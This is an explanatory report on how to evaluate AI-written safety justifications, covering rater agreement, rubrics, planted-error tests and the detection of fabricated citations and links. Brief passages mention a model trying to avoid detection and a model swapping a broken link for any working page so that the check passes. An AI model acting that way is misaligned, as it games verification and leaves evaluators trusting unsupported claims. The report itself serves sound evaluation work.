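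Few experiments seem to have had people grade reasoning step by step, so it isn't known how many errors the method would catch or how much time it would add. Asking raters which of two justifications they prefer is quicker, but it doesn't measure the same thing.

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) examines what predicts such preferences. The researchers took 1,367 math and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and 80 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Three language models scored the written reasoning on 12 qualities, and the researchers scored a sample themselves. They then trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from the scores and measured how much each quality contributed to its predictions.

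Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors overall. The study defines plausibility as whether the reasoning sounds right or seems believable, "regardless of truth". With the researchers' own scores for Chatbot Arena, completeness ranked first, plausibility second and correctness fourth. For MT-Bench, correctness ranked first and plausibility wasn't in the top five.

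These rankings are uncertain because correct reasoning often sounds plausible, which makes correctness and plausibility hard to separate, and because only the three lead authors did the human scoring. The questions were also about maths and logic rather than safety. But the results fit what Wen and colleagues found with consistent arguments for wrong answers. People value correctness but also respond to how believable the reasoning sounds, and a preference doesn't show which of the two decided it. A rater can also prefer the better of two justifications when neither is sound.

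### When there are too many citations to check

A long report can have more citations than anyone has time to check. If a rater checks a random sample, the chance of finding a fault depends on the number of citations (n), the number that are faulty (f) and the number checked (k).

It is easiest to start with the chance of finding nothing. The first citation drawn is good with probability (n − f)/n. If it is good, n − 1 citations remain, of which n − f − 1 are good, so the second is also good with probability (n − f − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying these fractions for all k draws gives the chance that every citation in the sample is good. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one fault:

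P = 1 − [(n − f)/n × (n − f − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − f − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)]

Suppose a report has 113 citations, 15 of them fabricated, and a rater checks ten at random. The chance that all ten are real is 98/113 × 97/112 × … × 89/104, or about 0.23, so the rater has a 77% chance of finding at least one fabrication. If only three of the 113 citations are fabricated, that chance falls to 24%.

| Citations checked, out of 113 | 1 faulty | 3 faulty | 15 faulty |
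|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 24% | 77% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% | 96% |
| 40 | 35% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 71 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Checking a small sample of citations is therefore likely to expose fabrications when a report is full of them but may miss them when there are only a few, so a sample with no faults is weak reassurance. Even if 28 of the 113 citations were faulty, about one in 20 samples of ten citations would contain no faults.

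The formula also assumes that the rater recognises every fault in the sample. If three of the 113 are faulty and the sample is ten, a rater who notices only half of the faults has about a 13% chance of catching one, rather than 24%. Software should draw the sample, because people might pick the sources that are easiest to open.

Random sampling gives every citation the same chance of being checked, which is wrong for a justification that depends on a few of them. If the fever-medicine justification had 113 citations, a random sample of ten would miss the one to source E 91% of the time. The rater should therefore check the citations for every decisive claim and randomly sample only the rest. The rater should also keep the two sets of results separate and use only the random sample to estimate how many of the remaining citations are faulty.

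## Choosing raters, writing rubrics and measuring agreement

A good sample of citations is of little use if the raters can't recognise a bad citation. Anyone running a safety evaluation has to choose raters, tell them what to look for and find out how often they are right. Evaluators usually treat agreement between raters as evidence that the raters are good, but even qualified people often disagree about long texts.

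### How often experts agree about long reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that research systems answer with long cited reports. A model judge scores each report on four criteria: coverage of the necessary points, relevance to the question, citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims) and citation recall (the share of claims that their citations fully support). The overall score is the average of the four.

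To see whether these scores matched human opinion, the researchers hired five experts through Upwork, four in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an expert read three reports and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes. In a longer version, which took 90 minutes, the expert also rated each report on the four criteria. The main experiment used the short version on 200 questions. This produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts ranked each pair.

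The two experts gave the same result for 55.0% of pairs, if a tie declared by only one expert counts as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report 82.9% agreement with half credit for such cases, but half credit on all of the remaining 45% of pairs would bring agreement to only 77.5%. Full credit would explain the figure. If they gave full credit, the experts preferred opposite reports for about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether one report was better than the other.

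Agreement also depended on which systems the experts compared. It was 55.3% when they compared the two best systems and 73.1% when they compared the best with the worst. The model judge's agreement with the experts varied even more, from 43.4% to 83.7%. High agreement may therefore only mean that the texts were easy to tell apart.

The judge agreed with the experts more when ranking systems than when ranking single reports. Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Much of the disagreement about systems came from Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. The researchers had put all the reports into the same format, which may have made Elicit's look worse. Without Elicit, tau for systems rose to 0.70. Because one system can change the statistic so much, it is only a rough guide,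 but the pattern is plausible because averaging over many reports cancels out individual quirks. In a safety evaluation, someone may have only one justification to grade, and an overall preference is least informative in that case.

### Does a rater need to know the subject?

Hwang and colleagues also used the longer task to compare two levels of expertise. In the near-expert condition, the four computer scientists each chose five questions close to their own field, giving 60 pairs of reports. In the deep-expert condition, all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, giving 75 pairs. The table shows how often the judge's scores agreed with the experts' overall preferences and with their ratings on the same criterion.

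| Judge's score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same criterion | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

To find out whether a judge measures coverage well, researchers have to ask people about coverage, because the experts often preferred reports for other reasons. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Looking only at preferences could therefore make the judge seem unable to assess coverage. Agreement on citation precision hardly changed, partly because the experts and the judge had picked different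 claims to check. It was higher in a follow-up that gave both the same claims.

Overall, the judge agreed more with near-experts than with deep experts, but on relevance it agreed more with deep experts. The researchers then showed experts 151 passages where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, along with the judge's reasons where available. The experts could keep their answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. Both groups kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often than deep experts, who more often called the difference subjective.

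Near-experts may have switched because they learned something from the judge's reasons, or because they couldn't see the flaws in those reasons. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody independently established the right answer. For the same reason, higher agreement with near-experts doesn't show that near-experts are better raters.

The samples are also small. The judge agreed with near-experts on 39 of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 43 of 75. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points more agreement with deep experts to 24 points more with near-experts, and the true uncertainty is larger because three pairs came from each question. The two conditions also used different questions, one of the systems differed, and one condition had an extra rater.

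A larger study gives a better idea of what specialists contribute. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists grade peer reviews of papers in their own subfields. The 82 papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and three AI models wrote the rest. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and grading them took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per rating.

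The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance as 0, 1 or 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they then decided whether it came with enough evidence. This order spares raters from judging the importance of a flaw that doesn't exist. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
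|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Scoring the criteria separately showed that the models were wrong more often than the best human reviewers but raised more significant points, which a single score would have hidden. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best humans was statistically significant. When the same scientists judged whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 48.6% of papers, a less impressive result. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers made 8.8 on average. Kim and colleagues think this limit made the test stricter for the models, but it probably also helped them, because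 they could leave out their minor points.

The scientists' comments show where subject knowledge mattered. In 54 of their 260 comments about the models' weaknesses, the scientists complained that a model didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that this information stays inside CERN and that nobody expects a paper to include it. A capable outsider would probably have accepted the criticism. Another 37 comments were about models that wrongly reported that something was missing from the paper, and a careful non-specialist could have caught many of those errors.

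The same division of labour seems sensible for safety evaluations, though none of these studies tested it there. Trained generalists can compare claims with sources, and specialists can spend their time judging whether the evidence for the decisive claims would satisfy someone in the field.

### When high agreement hides disagreement about faults

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist graded the same 908 criticisms. The two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.82. Both statistics correct for chance agreement with the same basic formula, but they estimate chance agreement differently.

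The published figures fit two raters who each called about 89% of the criticisms correct. For kappa, chance agreement is then 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.804. For AC1 with two labels, it is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.196. Putting these into the formula gives:

- kappa = (0.858 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.28
- AC1 = (0.858 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.196) ≈ 0.82

Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 because kappa can be very low when one label dominates, even if raters nearly always agree. AC1 is a reasonable measure of overall consistency, but the low kappa here also reflects a practical problem. At the rates above, both scientists called the same criticism incorrect about 4% of the time, and only one did about 14% of the time. So when one scientist found a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

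Evaluators grade justifications to find faults, so they should publish how often raters agreed on the faults as well as the overall agreement rate. The same applies to model judges. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other, but a judge that called every criticism correct would have done about as well.

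Agreement on significance was lower, at 59.9% across the three levels. As in the Allen Institute's results, experts differed most when judging how much something mattered.

### Why a good ranking doesn't justify a pass mark

The most direct evidence from a safety evaluation comes from *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities of language models. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well a model kept to its limits under pressure, and 50 answers for potential harm. They couldn't see the model's name or the judge's score. The experts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.912 for the conversations and 0.853 for the answers.

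The model judge ranked the items similarly to the experts' average, with rank correlations (Spearman's rho) of 0.777 and 0.627. But on a 100-point scale, it scored the conversations 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and the answers 18.4 points higher. Because a high score is reassuring for a conversation but worrying for an answer, the judge made the models look safer in the conversation test and more dangerous in the answer test.

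Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so it misses differences in the scores themselves. Suppose experts give four texts scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a judge gives them 55, 65, 75 and 85. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But with a pass mark of 60, the experts pass two texts and the judge passes three.

Subtracting the average difference from every score wouldn't correct the judge's scores, because the difference varied. The judge scored 17 points above the experts on conversations it rated safe, 31 points above on borderline ones and 40 points above on those it rated unsafe. Individual differences varied even more, with 95% limits from 28 points below the experts to 75 above. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models and make no claims about absolute risk. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. A newer one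 might score closer to the experts, but its developers would have to test that.

Close agreement between experts doesn't show where to set the pass mark either. The three experts' average scores for the conversations were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2, so with a pass mark of 60, the average score would pass for two experts and fail for the third. The intraclass correlation was still high because the conversations differed from each other much more than the experts did.

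To set a pass mark, an evaluator could have experts decide which justifications are acceptable in a sample that includes extra cases near the proposed mark. The evaluator can then choose the mark and count how many unacceptable justifications pass and how many acceptable ones fail. The evaluator needs a second sample to test the mark, because results on the first will make it look better than it is.

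### Writing criteria that raters can apply

Raters can also disagree because they have understood the instructions differently. For the fever-medicine justification, a vague criterion would be:

> The justification gives adequate evidence that the dose is safe.

One rater might accept any relevant reference as adequate, while another might expect proof. A more usable criterion is:

> Does a cited source give a maximum single dose for a child of this weight? Answer yes, no or can't tell, and quote the sentence.

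This criterion tests one thing, and a second rater can check the quotation. The rubric needs a separate criterion for whether the recommended dose is below the maximum.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used similar rules to write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of chatbot replies. Each rubric had two to ten yes-or-no criteria, and each criterion had only one requirement. Annotators wrote the criteria from the user's instruction without seeing the replies, so they couldn't tailor them to an answer they already liked.

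In a further test, model judges had to pick the reply that people preferred. With rubrics that the models wrote themselves, DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 57.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 58.0%. With the human rubrics, they were right 84.9% and 85.3% of the time. Across seven models, using the human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points.

In one example, a user asked how much 120,000 would earn over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the reply to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the calculation, so it gave a higher score to a reply that assumed 3%. A rubric for a safety justification could have the same weakness if it rewarded accurate calculations based on a figure that nobody had established.

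The size of the gain may not carry over to other settings, because the researchers deliberately selected misleading pairs and tested model judges rather than human raters. Hwang and colleagues also had five experts rank three rubrics for each of 25 questions. The experts preferred the rubric that a model compiled from points pooled from several sources, which won 70% of its comparisons, compared with 28% for human-written rubrics. They were judging how complete and usable the rubrics looked, not whether they led to correct verdicts. A reasonable compromise is to let a model suggest criteria and have a specialist remove the irrelevant ones and add what is missing.

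Good criteria also need a rule for combining them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one reply didn't provide it, but chose that reply because its explanation was better. To prevent this, the evaluator can decide beforehand which criteria are required and automatically fail any justification that misses one. The rubric should also have a space for faults that no criterion covers, since its writer can't anticipate all of them.

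### Keeping disagreements on record

When two annotators wrote different rubrics for RubricBench, a senior reviewer merged them and dropped any criteria without consensus. That makes sense for a rubric, because a disputed criterion is of little use to raters. Dropping disputed claims from a graded justification is riskier, because one of them may be decisive.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) kept such disagreements in its data. It contains five datasets of long solutions and arguments in which experts marked errors. One dataset includes model-written arguments about surgery, and two doctors reviewed every sentence of these. The researchers labelled a sentence flawed if both doctors found a serious problem, correct if neither did and ambiguous if only one did. Of 2,383 sentences, 598 were flawed, 1,306 were correct and 479 were ambiguous. Forcing a decision would have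 hidden the doctors' disagreement about one sentence in five.

People can disagree for good reasons. For 97 of the 319 medical questions in another of the datasets, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer. The clinicians or the answer key may have been wrong, but many of the clinicians had also trained in Britain, while the questions assumed American practice. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable instead of deciding which side was right.

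For safety justifications, raters should independently record their verdicts and reasons before any discussion. They can then read each other's reasons and choose one of the Allen Institute's three options: keep the verdict, switch it, or call the difference subjective. If they dispute a fact, such as whether a source gives a dose limit, a third person can check the source and decide. Evaluators should keep the original verdicts and calculate agreement from those, because discussion is meant to make people agree. If the raters still disagree about a decisive claim, the published result should mention the disagreement.

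### Testing raters with planted errors

Raters can agree because they all missed the same mistake. To measure how much they miss, an evaluator can plant known mistakes in some of the texts, alongside claims that specialists have confirmed as sound.

Suppose a rater finds 14 of 20 planted errors and flags 3 of 30 sound claims. The detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Both rates are needed because a rater who flagged everything would find every error. With so few items, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are about 48% to 85% for detection and 3% to 26% for false alarms.

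At these rates, if 5 of 100 claims in a real justification are wrong, this rater would on average catch 3.5 of them and flag 9.5 sound ones. Only about a quarter of the flags would mark real errors, so each flag should lead to a second look and not to an automatic failure.

FindTheFlaws provides ready-made material for such tests. For 191 difficult science questions, specialists reviewed a model's wrong solutions and usually revised them so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe them. They also recorded the step with the first error. In another dataset, a model inserted errors into solutions to 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance, and the researchers checked and corrected its work. The medical dataset contains GPT-4's own mistakes, which are more natural, but experts could sometimes disagree about what the mistake is.

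Raters should have to describe each error as well as flag it. In the legal arguments from FindTheFlaws, one expert flagged 81.6% of the flawed sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, but the expert's explanation matched the recorded error for only 58.7% of them. Some of the other flags may have been right for a different reason, or the model that compared the explanations may have made mistakes. The hardest cases were arguments with a correct conclusion about whether a program worked but faulty reasoning. Experts' descriptions of the error matched the recorded one in only 26.4% of those.

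Planted errors can also help choose raters, since formal qualifications may be a poor guide. Among the nine doctors who second-reviewed the medical questions, agreement with the answer key ranged only from 50.7% to 58.8%, and a doctor who had not yet completed licensing tied for second. The questions were deliberately difficult and no doctor answered more than 70 of them, so the small differences may be due to chance, but they do not support choosing raters by seniority alone.

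Planted errors should resemble the faults that matter in the evaluation, such as a lost qualifier or a citation to a source that doesn't support its claim. Even then, they may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a model trying to avoid detection might make different mistakes. A 70% detection rate on planted errors therefore helps compare raters but doesn't prove that they miss only 30% of real faults. Evaluators also have to remove the altered texts before calculating any model's score.

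Raters shouldn't know how many errors to expect. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. The main clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, though the other reviewers' rate hardly changed. If raters in a test know that nearly half the claims contain planted errors, they may search much harder than they would in a real evaluation.

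## Checking that a cited source exists

Whether source F in the fever-medicine justification exists is a simple question of fact, unlike some faults that are hard for even a good rater to find. Software can check that each cited source exists, so nobody has to rely on a sample.

People often miss invented references when they read them without looking them up. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, scanned 4,841 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 references in about 50 papers that they call hallucinated. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. Some of the references contained obvious placeholders. One listed its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, another listed "Firstname Lastname",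 and several had identifiers ending in "XXXX".

The list shows that several experts can approve a paper with an obvious placeholder in its references. It covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many invented references reviewers catch. Many reviewers probably never looked, since checking citations tends to be a small part of their work.

GPTZero sells the detector, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its list of 100 references also includes some real papers cited with wrong details, so fewer than 100 of the sources don't exist. One reference, for example, omits two of a real paper's authors, adds a wrong one and gives the wrong conference.

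### From a reference to a verdict

An existence check can follow these steps:

1. Copy the reference exactly as the model gave it, then split it into title, authors, venue (the journal, conference or publisher), year, link and identifier. An identifier is a permanent code for a publication, such as a DOI.
2. Open the link or look up the identifier, and record the title and authors of whatever it leads to.
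3. If that doesn't produce a match, search scholarly indexes for the title and authors. Crossref and OpenAlex cover many subjects, and PubMed covers medicine.
4. If the indexes have nothing, search the web for the exact title, including the website of the organisation that supposedly published it.
5. Compare each field of the reference with the closest record.
6. Return one of the four verdicts below.

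| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every field matches, apart from differences in style | Real |
| The reference clearly identifies one existing work, but at least one field is wrong | Real with wrong details |
| The places that should list the work have no record of it, or the fields belong to different works | Fabricated |
| The checker can't search the places that should list the work, or can't settle whether a field matches | Undecided |

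The first step, extracting the references, can make a correct reference look wrong if the software garbles a name. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a checker called CiteTracer that reads references from PDFs. A parser with fixed rules extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

A checker also needs rules for what counts as a match. CiteTracer ignores capitals and punctuation, and it accepts initials, common abbreviations of venues and author lists that end in "et al." It treats a missing author without "et al." or authors in the wrong order as an error. Researchers often post a paper online a year before a journal publishes it, so *CiteAudit*, described below, allows some difference in the year. A sensible rule is to accept the year of either version.

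Some references combine details from two real works. One on GPTZero's list has the title of a paper about DeepFM, a method for recommending products, but the authors, year and venue of another paper. Nobody can tell which of the two papers it refers to, so "fabricated" is a better verdict than "real with wrong details".

Comparing the fields separately takes more work than computing one similarity score, but a single score can hide the difference between a harmless error and a serious one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) used such a score to check 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models that had no web search. Title similarity counted for 60 points out of 100, and authors and year for 20 each. Title similarity was the number of words the two titles shared, divided by the total number of distinct words in the two titles.

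Suppose a real paper's title has ten different words, and a model gives only the first four, with the right authors and year. The score is 0.4 × 60 + 20 + 20 = 64. If the model gives the full title and the right year but invents every author, the score is 60 + 0 + 20 = 80. Naser counted a reference as confirmed if it scored 80 or more, so the reference with invented authors would pass, but the one with the shortened title would not.

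The cutoff also greatly affects the results. Lowering it from 80 to 65 reduced the share of references that Naser counted as hallucinated from 41.7% to 17.4% across all ten models. At 80, the models' rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At 65, they ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%, and Haiku's rate was 22.8%.

The lower cutoff seems closer to the truth. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them. It also found 8 of 75 references that scored lower, so even the lower rates are probably a little too high. However, GPT-4.1 mini could have made mistakes too.

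### Why some references stay undecided

Automated checkers can't open every page that a person can. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from models with web search. For three of the models, websites refused access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links. Most of these refusals came from academic publishers, which often block automated visitors.

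Rao and colleagues then retried 600 links that their software couldn't classify, using an automated browser that behaves more like a person's. The browser displayed the page for 32% of the links, 11% were dead, and 57% led to a paywall or another barrier on a working website. The researchers count the blocked links as not dead, but some sites could block a visitor before checking whether the page exists. A blocked link may therefore show only that the website works, so it should stay undecided until someone with access opens it.

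Other sources are missing from scholarly indexes. CiteTracer automatically marks blog posts, code repositories, forum threads and notes on model releases as "potential", its name for undecided cases, and Li and colleagues left such sources out of their synthetic tests. This is a serious gap for safety evaluations, where much of the evidence may come from system cards, government reports and technical blogs. An index can't show that one of these sources is fabricated, but checking the publisher's own website might.

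A model judge that can answer "undecided" may still call a reference hallucinated when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, 271 references had details that the available records couldn't settle, such as a nickname or an unlisted volume number. GPT-5.5 could mark them as undecided, but it called 174 of them hallucinated.

If a decisive claim cites a source and the rater can't tell whether it exists, the rater should ask a library or the people who ran the evaluation for a copy. The rater will need the copy anyway to check whether the source supports the claim.

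### How often models invent links

Rao and colleagues took links from reports that ten systems had already written for a benchmark of 100 research questions. They counted a link as non-resolving if it returned an error or failed to connect, unless the site had refused access. They looked for each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified it as real but dead if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

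| System | Links | Non-resolving | Judged hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across the ten systems, 5.4% to 18.5% of links didn't resolve, and the researchers judged 3.0% to 13.3% to be hallucinated. They report a total of 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the benchmark.

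Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate largely reflects that product rather than deep research agents in general. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than six of the eight ordinary search models.

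Some of the likely errors make the hallucination rates too high, even though the researchers call the rates conservative lower bounds. If a real page disappears and the Wayback Machine never archived it, the method counts it as hallucinated. Gaps in the archive therefore make dead pages look like invented links, although the researchers argue at one point that gaps could make invented links look like dead pages. Some pages may also have disappeared after the reports were written but before the links were checked.

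Websites that limit traffic may also return an error for a page that exists when software sends too many requests. The main analysis counted links with this error as non-resolving, but in the sample of 600 links, 109 of the 110 with this error were live. Most of these errors came from Reddit. Rao and colleagues made an allowance for Reddit links in part of the study, but they describe none for other sites.

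Other errors make the rates too low. The check counts a link as working even if an invented address leads to an unrelated page, or to a "not found" message that the site sends as an ordinary page. Some of the links that websites blocked the check from opening may also be invented. The study doesn't measure whether these errors outweigh the others, so 3% to 13% is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

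All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. Newer models aren't always better at this. In Naser's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 at both cutoffs, while GPT-5 mini did much better than GPT-4o mini.

Rao and colleagues also checked 168,021 links from three models released in 2025, which had answered experts' questions in 32 fields. The share that didn't resolve was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

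These figures need care because the researchers took the links from the search tools' records. Many were probably pages a search engine had found rather than addresses a model had written. If so, the failures mostly show how often an automated check can't open a real page, and a failed link to a medical source is weak evidence that a model invented it.

### When models check their own links

Models can remove many bad links by testing them before answering. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which opens a link and looks for missing pages in the Wayback Machine. On 435 questions, the share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

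The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably underestimates. They leave out links that the tool couldn't classify, which made up 10% to 20% of the total. If 11% of those were dead, as in the sample of 600, they would add one or two percentage points to the rates. The paper's breakdown also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with a final rate of 0.6% unless the breakdown includes links that the model later replaced.

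GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, had a tool for checking links but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work. Evaluators should therefore run their own check on the finished justification, even if the model had such a tool.

A working link also doesn't show that the source supports the claim, and a model can fix a broken link by replacing it with a link to any page that opens. If it replaced the citation to source F with a link to a hospital's home page, the new link would pass the check, but the claim that side effects are uncommon would still have no support.

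### How accurate are the detectors?

Detectors for scholarly references do more than test links. CiteTracer first looks for a reference among those it has already verified, then follows any links, searches eight scholarly indexes and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it finds enough evidence that the reference is real. Fixed rules compare the fields, and language models judge the cases that the rules can't settle. Its verdicts use 12 codes in three classes:

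| Class | What the codes cover | Closest of the four verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Real (3 codes) | Exact matches, differences in style, author lists shortened with "et al." | Real |
| Potential (3 codes) | Variants of an author's name, non-academic sources, minor details that no index lists | Undecided |
| Hallucinated (6 codes) | A wrong title, author list, venue, year, identifier or minor detail such as page numbers | Real with wrong details, or fabricated |

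CiteTracer's "hallucinated" class includes real papers cited with only the year wrong. Anyone who uses CiteTracer to look for fabricated citations has to separate out these cases afterwards.

Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 synthetic references, which were real references either altered in controlled ways or left unchanged. It chose the correct code for 97.1% of them, with the three "real" codes counted as one. They also collected 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated, 807 of them from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. CiteTracer labelled 929 of these (also 97.1%) as hallucinated and put the other 28 in its "potential" class.

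The synthetic results probably overstate CiteTracer's accuracy. Li and colleagues added details to some of the undecided cases that none of CiteTracer's indexes listed, which is close to the criterion the system uses to recognise such cases. CiteTracer classified all 271 undecided references correctly. The real-world set avoids this problem, but it contains no genuine references, so it can't measure how often CiteTracer would wrongly flag one.

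Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested their own detector on invented and genuine references from real manuscripts. It labels each reference either "real" or "fake", so "fake" includes sources it can't find and real sources with a serious error in their details. The table compares the two detectors.

| Test | False references flagged | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
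| CiteTracer, synthetic references in a structured file | 1,154 of 1,156 (99.8%) | 34 of 1,023 (3.3%) |
| CiteTracer, synthetic references in PDFs | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) | 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) |
| CiteTracer, real submissions | 929 of 957 (97.1%) | Not tested |
| CiteAudit, synthetic references | 2,428 of 2,500 (97.1%) | 136 of 3,586 (3.8%) |
| CiteAudit, real manuscripts | 444 of 467 (95.1%) | 149 of 2,889 (5.2%) |

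The detectors' scores aren't directly comparable because the tests used different references. CiteTracer raised about twice as many false alarms with PDFs as with structured files, probably because of errors in reading the references.

Other systems wrongly flagged far more genuine references from real manuscripts than from Shi and colleagues' synthetic test. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 in the synthetic test but 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) from real manuscripts, and GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%. Shi and colleagues were testing a competitor, so someone independent should repeat the comparison.

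They argue that their synthetic references are realistic because GPTZero caught 72.4% of the false ones in both tests. But that rate doesn't measure performance on genuine references, where the two tests' results differed greatly. Reference lists in real manuscripts are messier than database records, so a low false-alarm rate on clean references may not hold in practice.

### Why a person has to confirm each flag

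As with the rater tested on planted errors, most of a detector's flags can be wrong if real faults are rare, even when it is far more accurate. Suppose a detector catches 97% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 3% of real ones. If 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fabricated references | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| 990 real references | 29.7 | 960.3 |

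Fewer than 10 of the roughly 39 flags are correct, or about one in four. If 100 of the 1,000 references were fabricated, about 78% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A flag therefore means little unless the rater has some idea of how common fabrication is.

For the same reason, CiteAudit's results on real manuscripts look better than they would in many other settings. About 75% of its flags were right in that test, where 14% of the references were false. If only 1% had been false and the error rates had stayed the same, about one flag in six would have been right.

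The problem is worse if a single flag can fail a whole document. If errors are independent, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of wrongly flagging at least one citation in a justification with 50 real ones. An evaluator who automatically failed every flagged document would reject most justifications like this, whose citations are all real.

The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, avoided this by having senior organisers examine every citation that an automated check flagged in the final versions of accepted papers. They rejected over 100 accepted papers for citing literature they had confirmed did not exist. ACL's statement doesn't give the number of flags, so the detector's false-alarm rate is unknown. ACL also reported that reviewers had found many non-existent references earlier in the process, so experts do catch some.

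Reviewing only the flagged references is much less work than checking every reference. In the example above, a person would examine about 39 references instead of 1,000, and on average fewer than one fabricated reference would go undetected. The person also has to deal with the undecided references, which could outnumber the flagged ones if many sources are paywalled or missing from the indexes.

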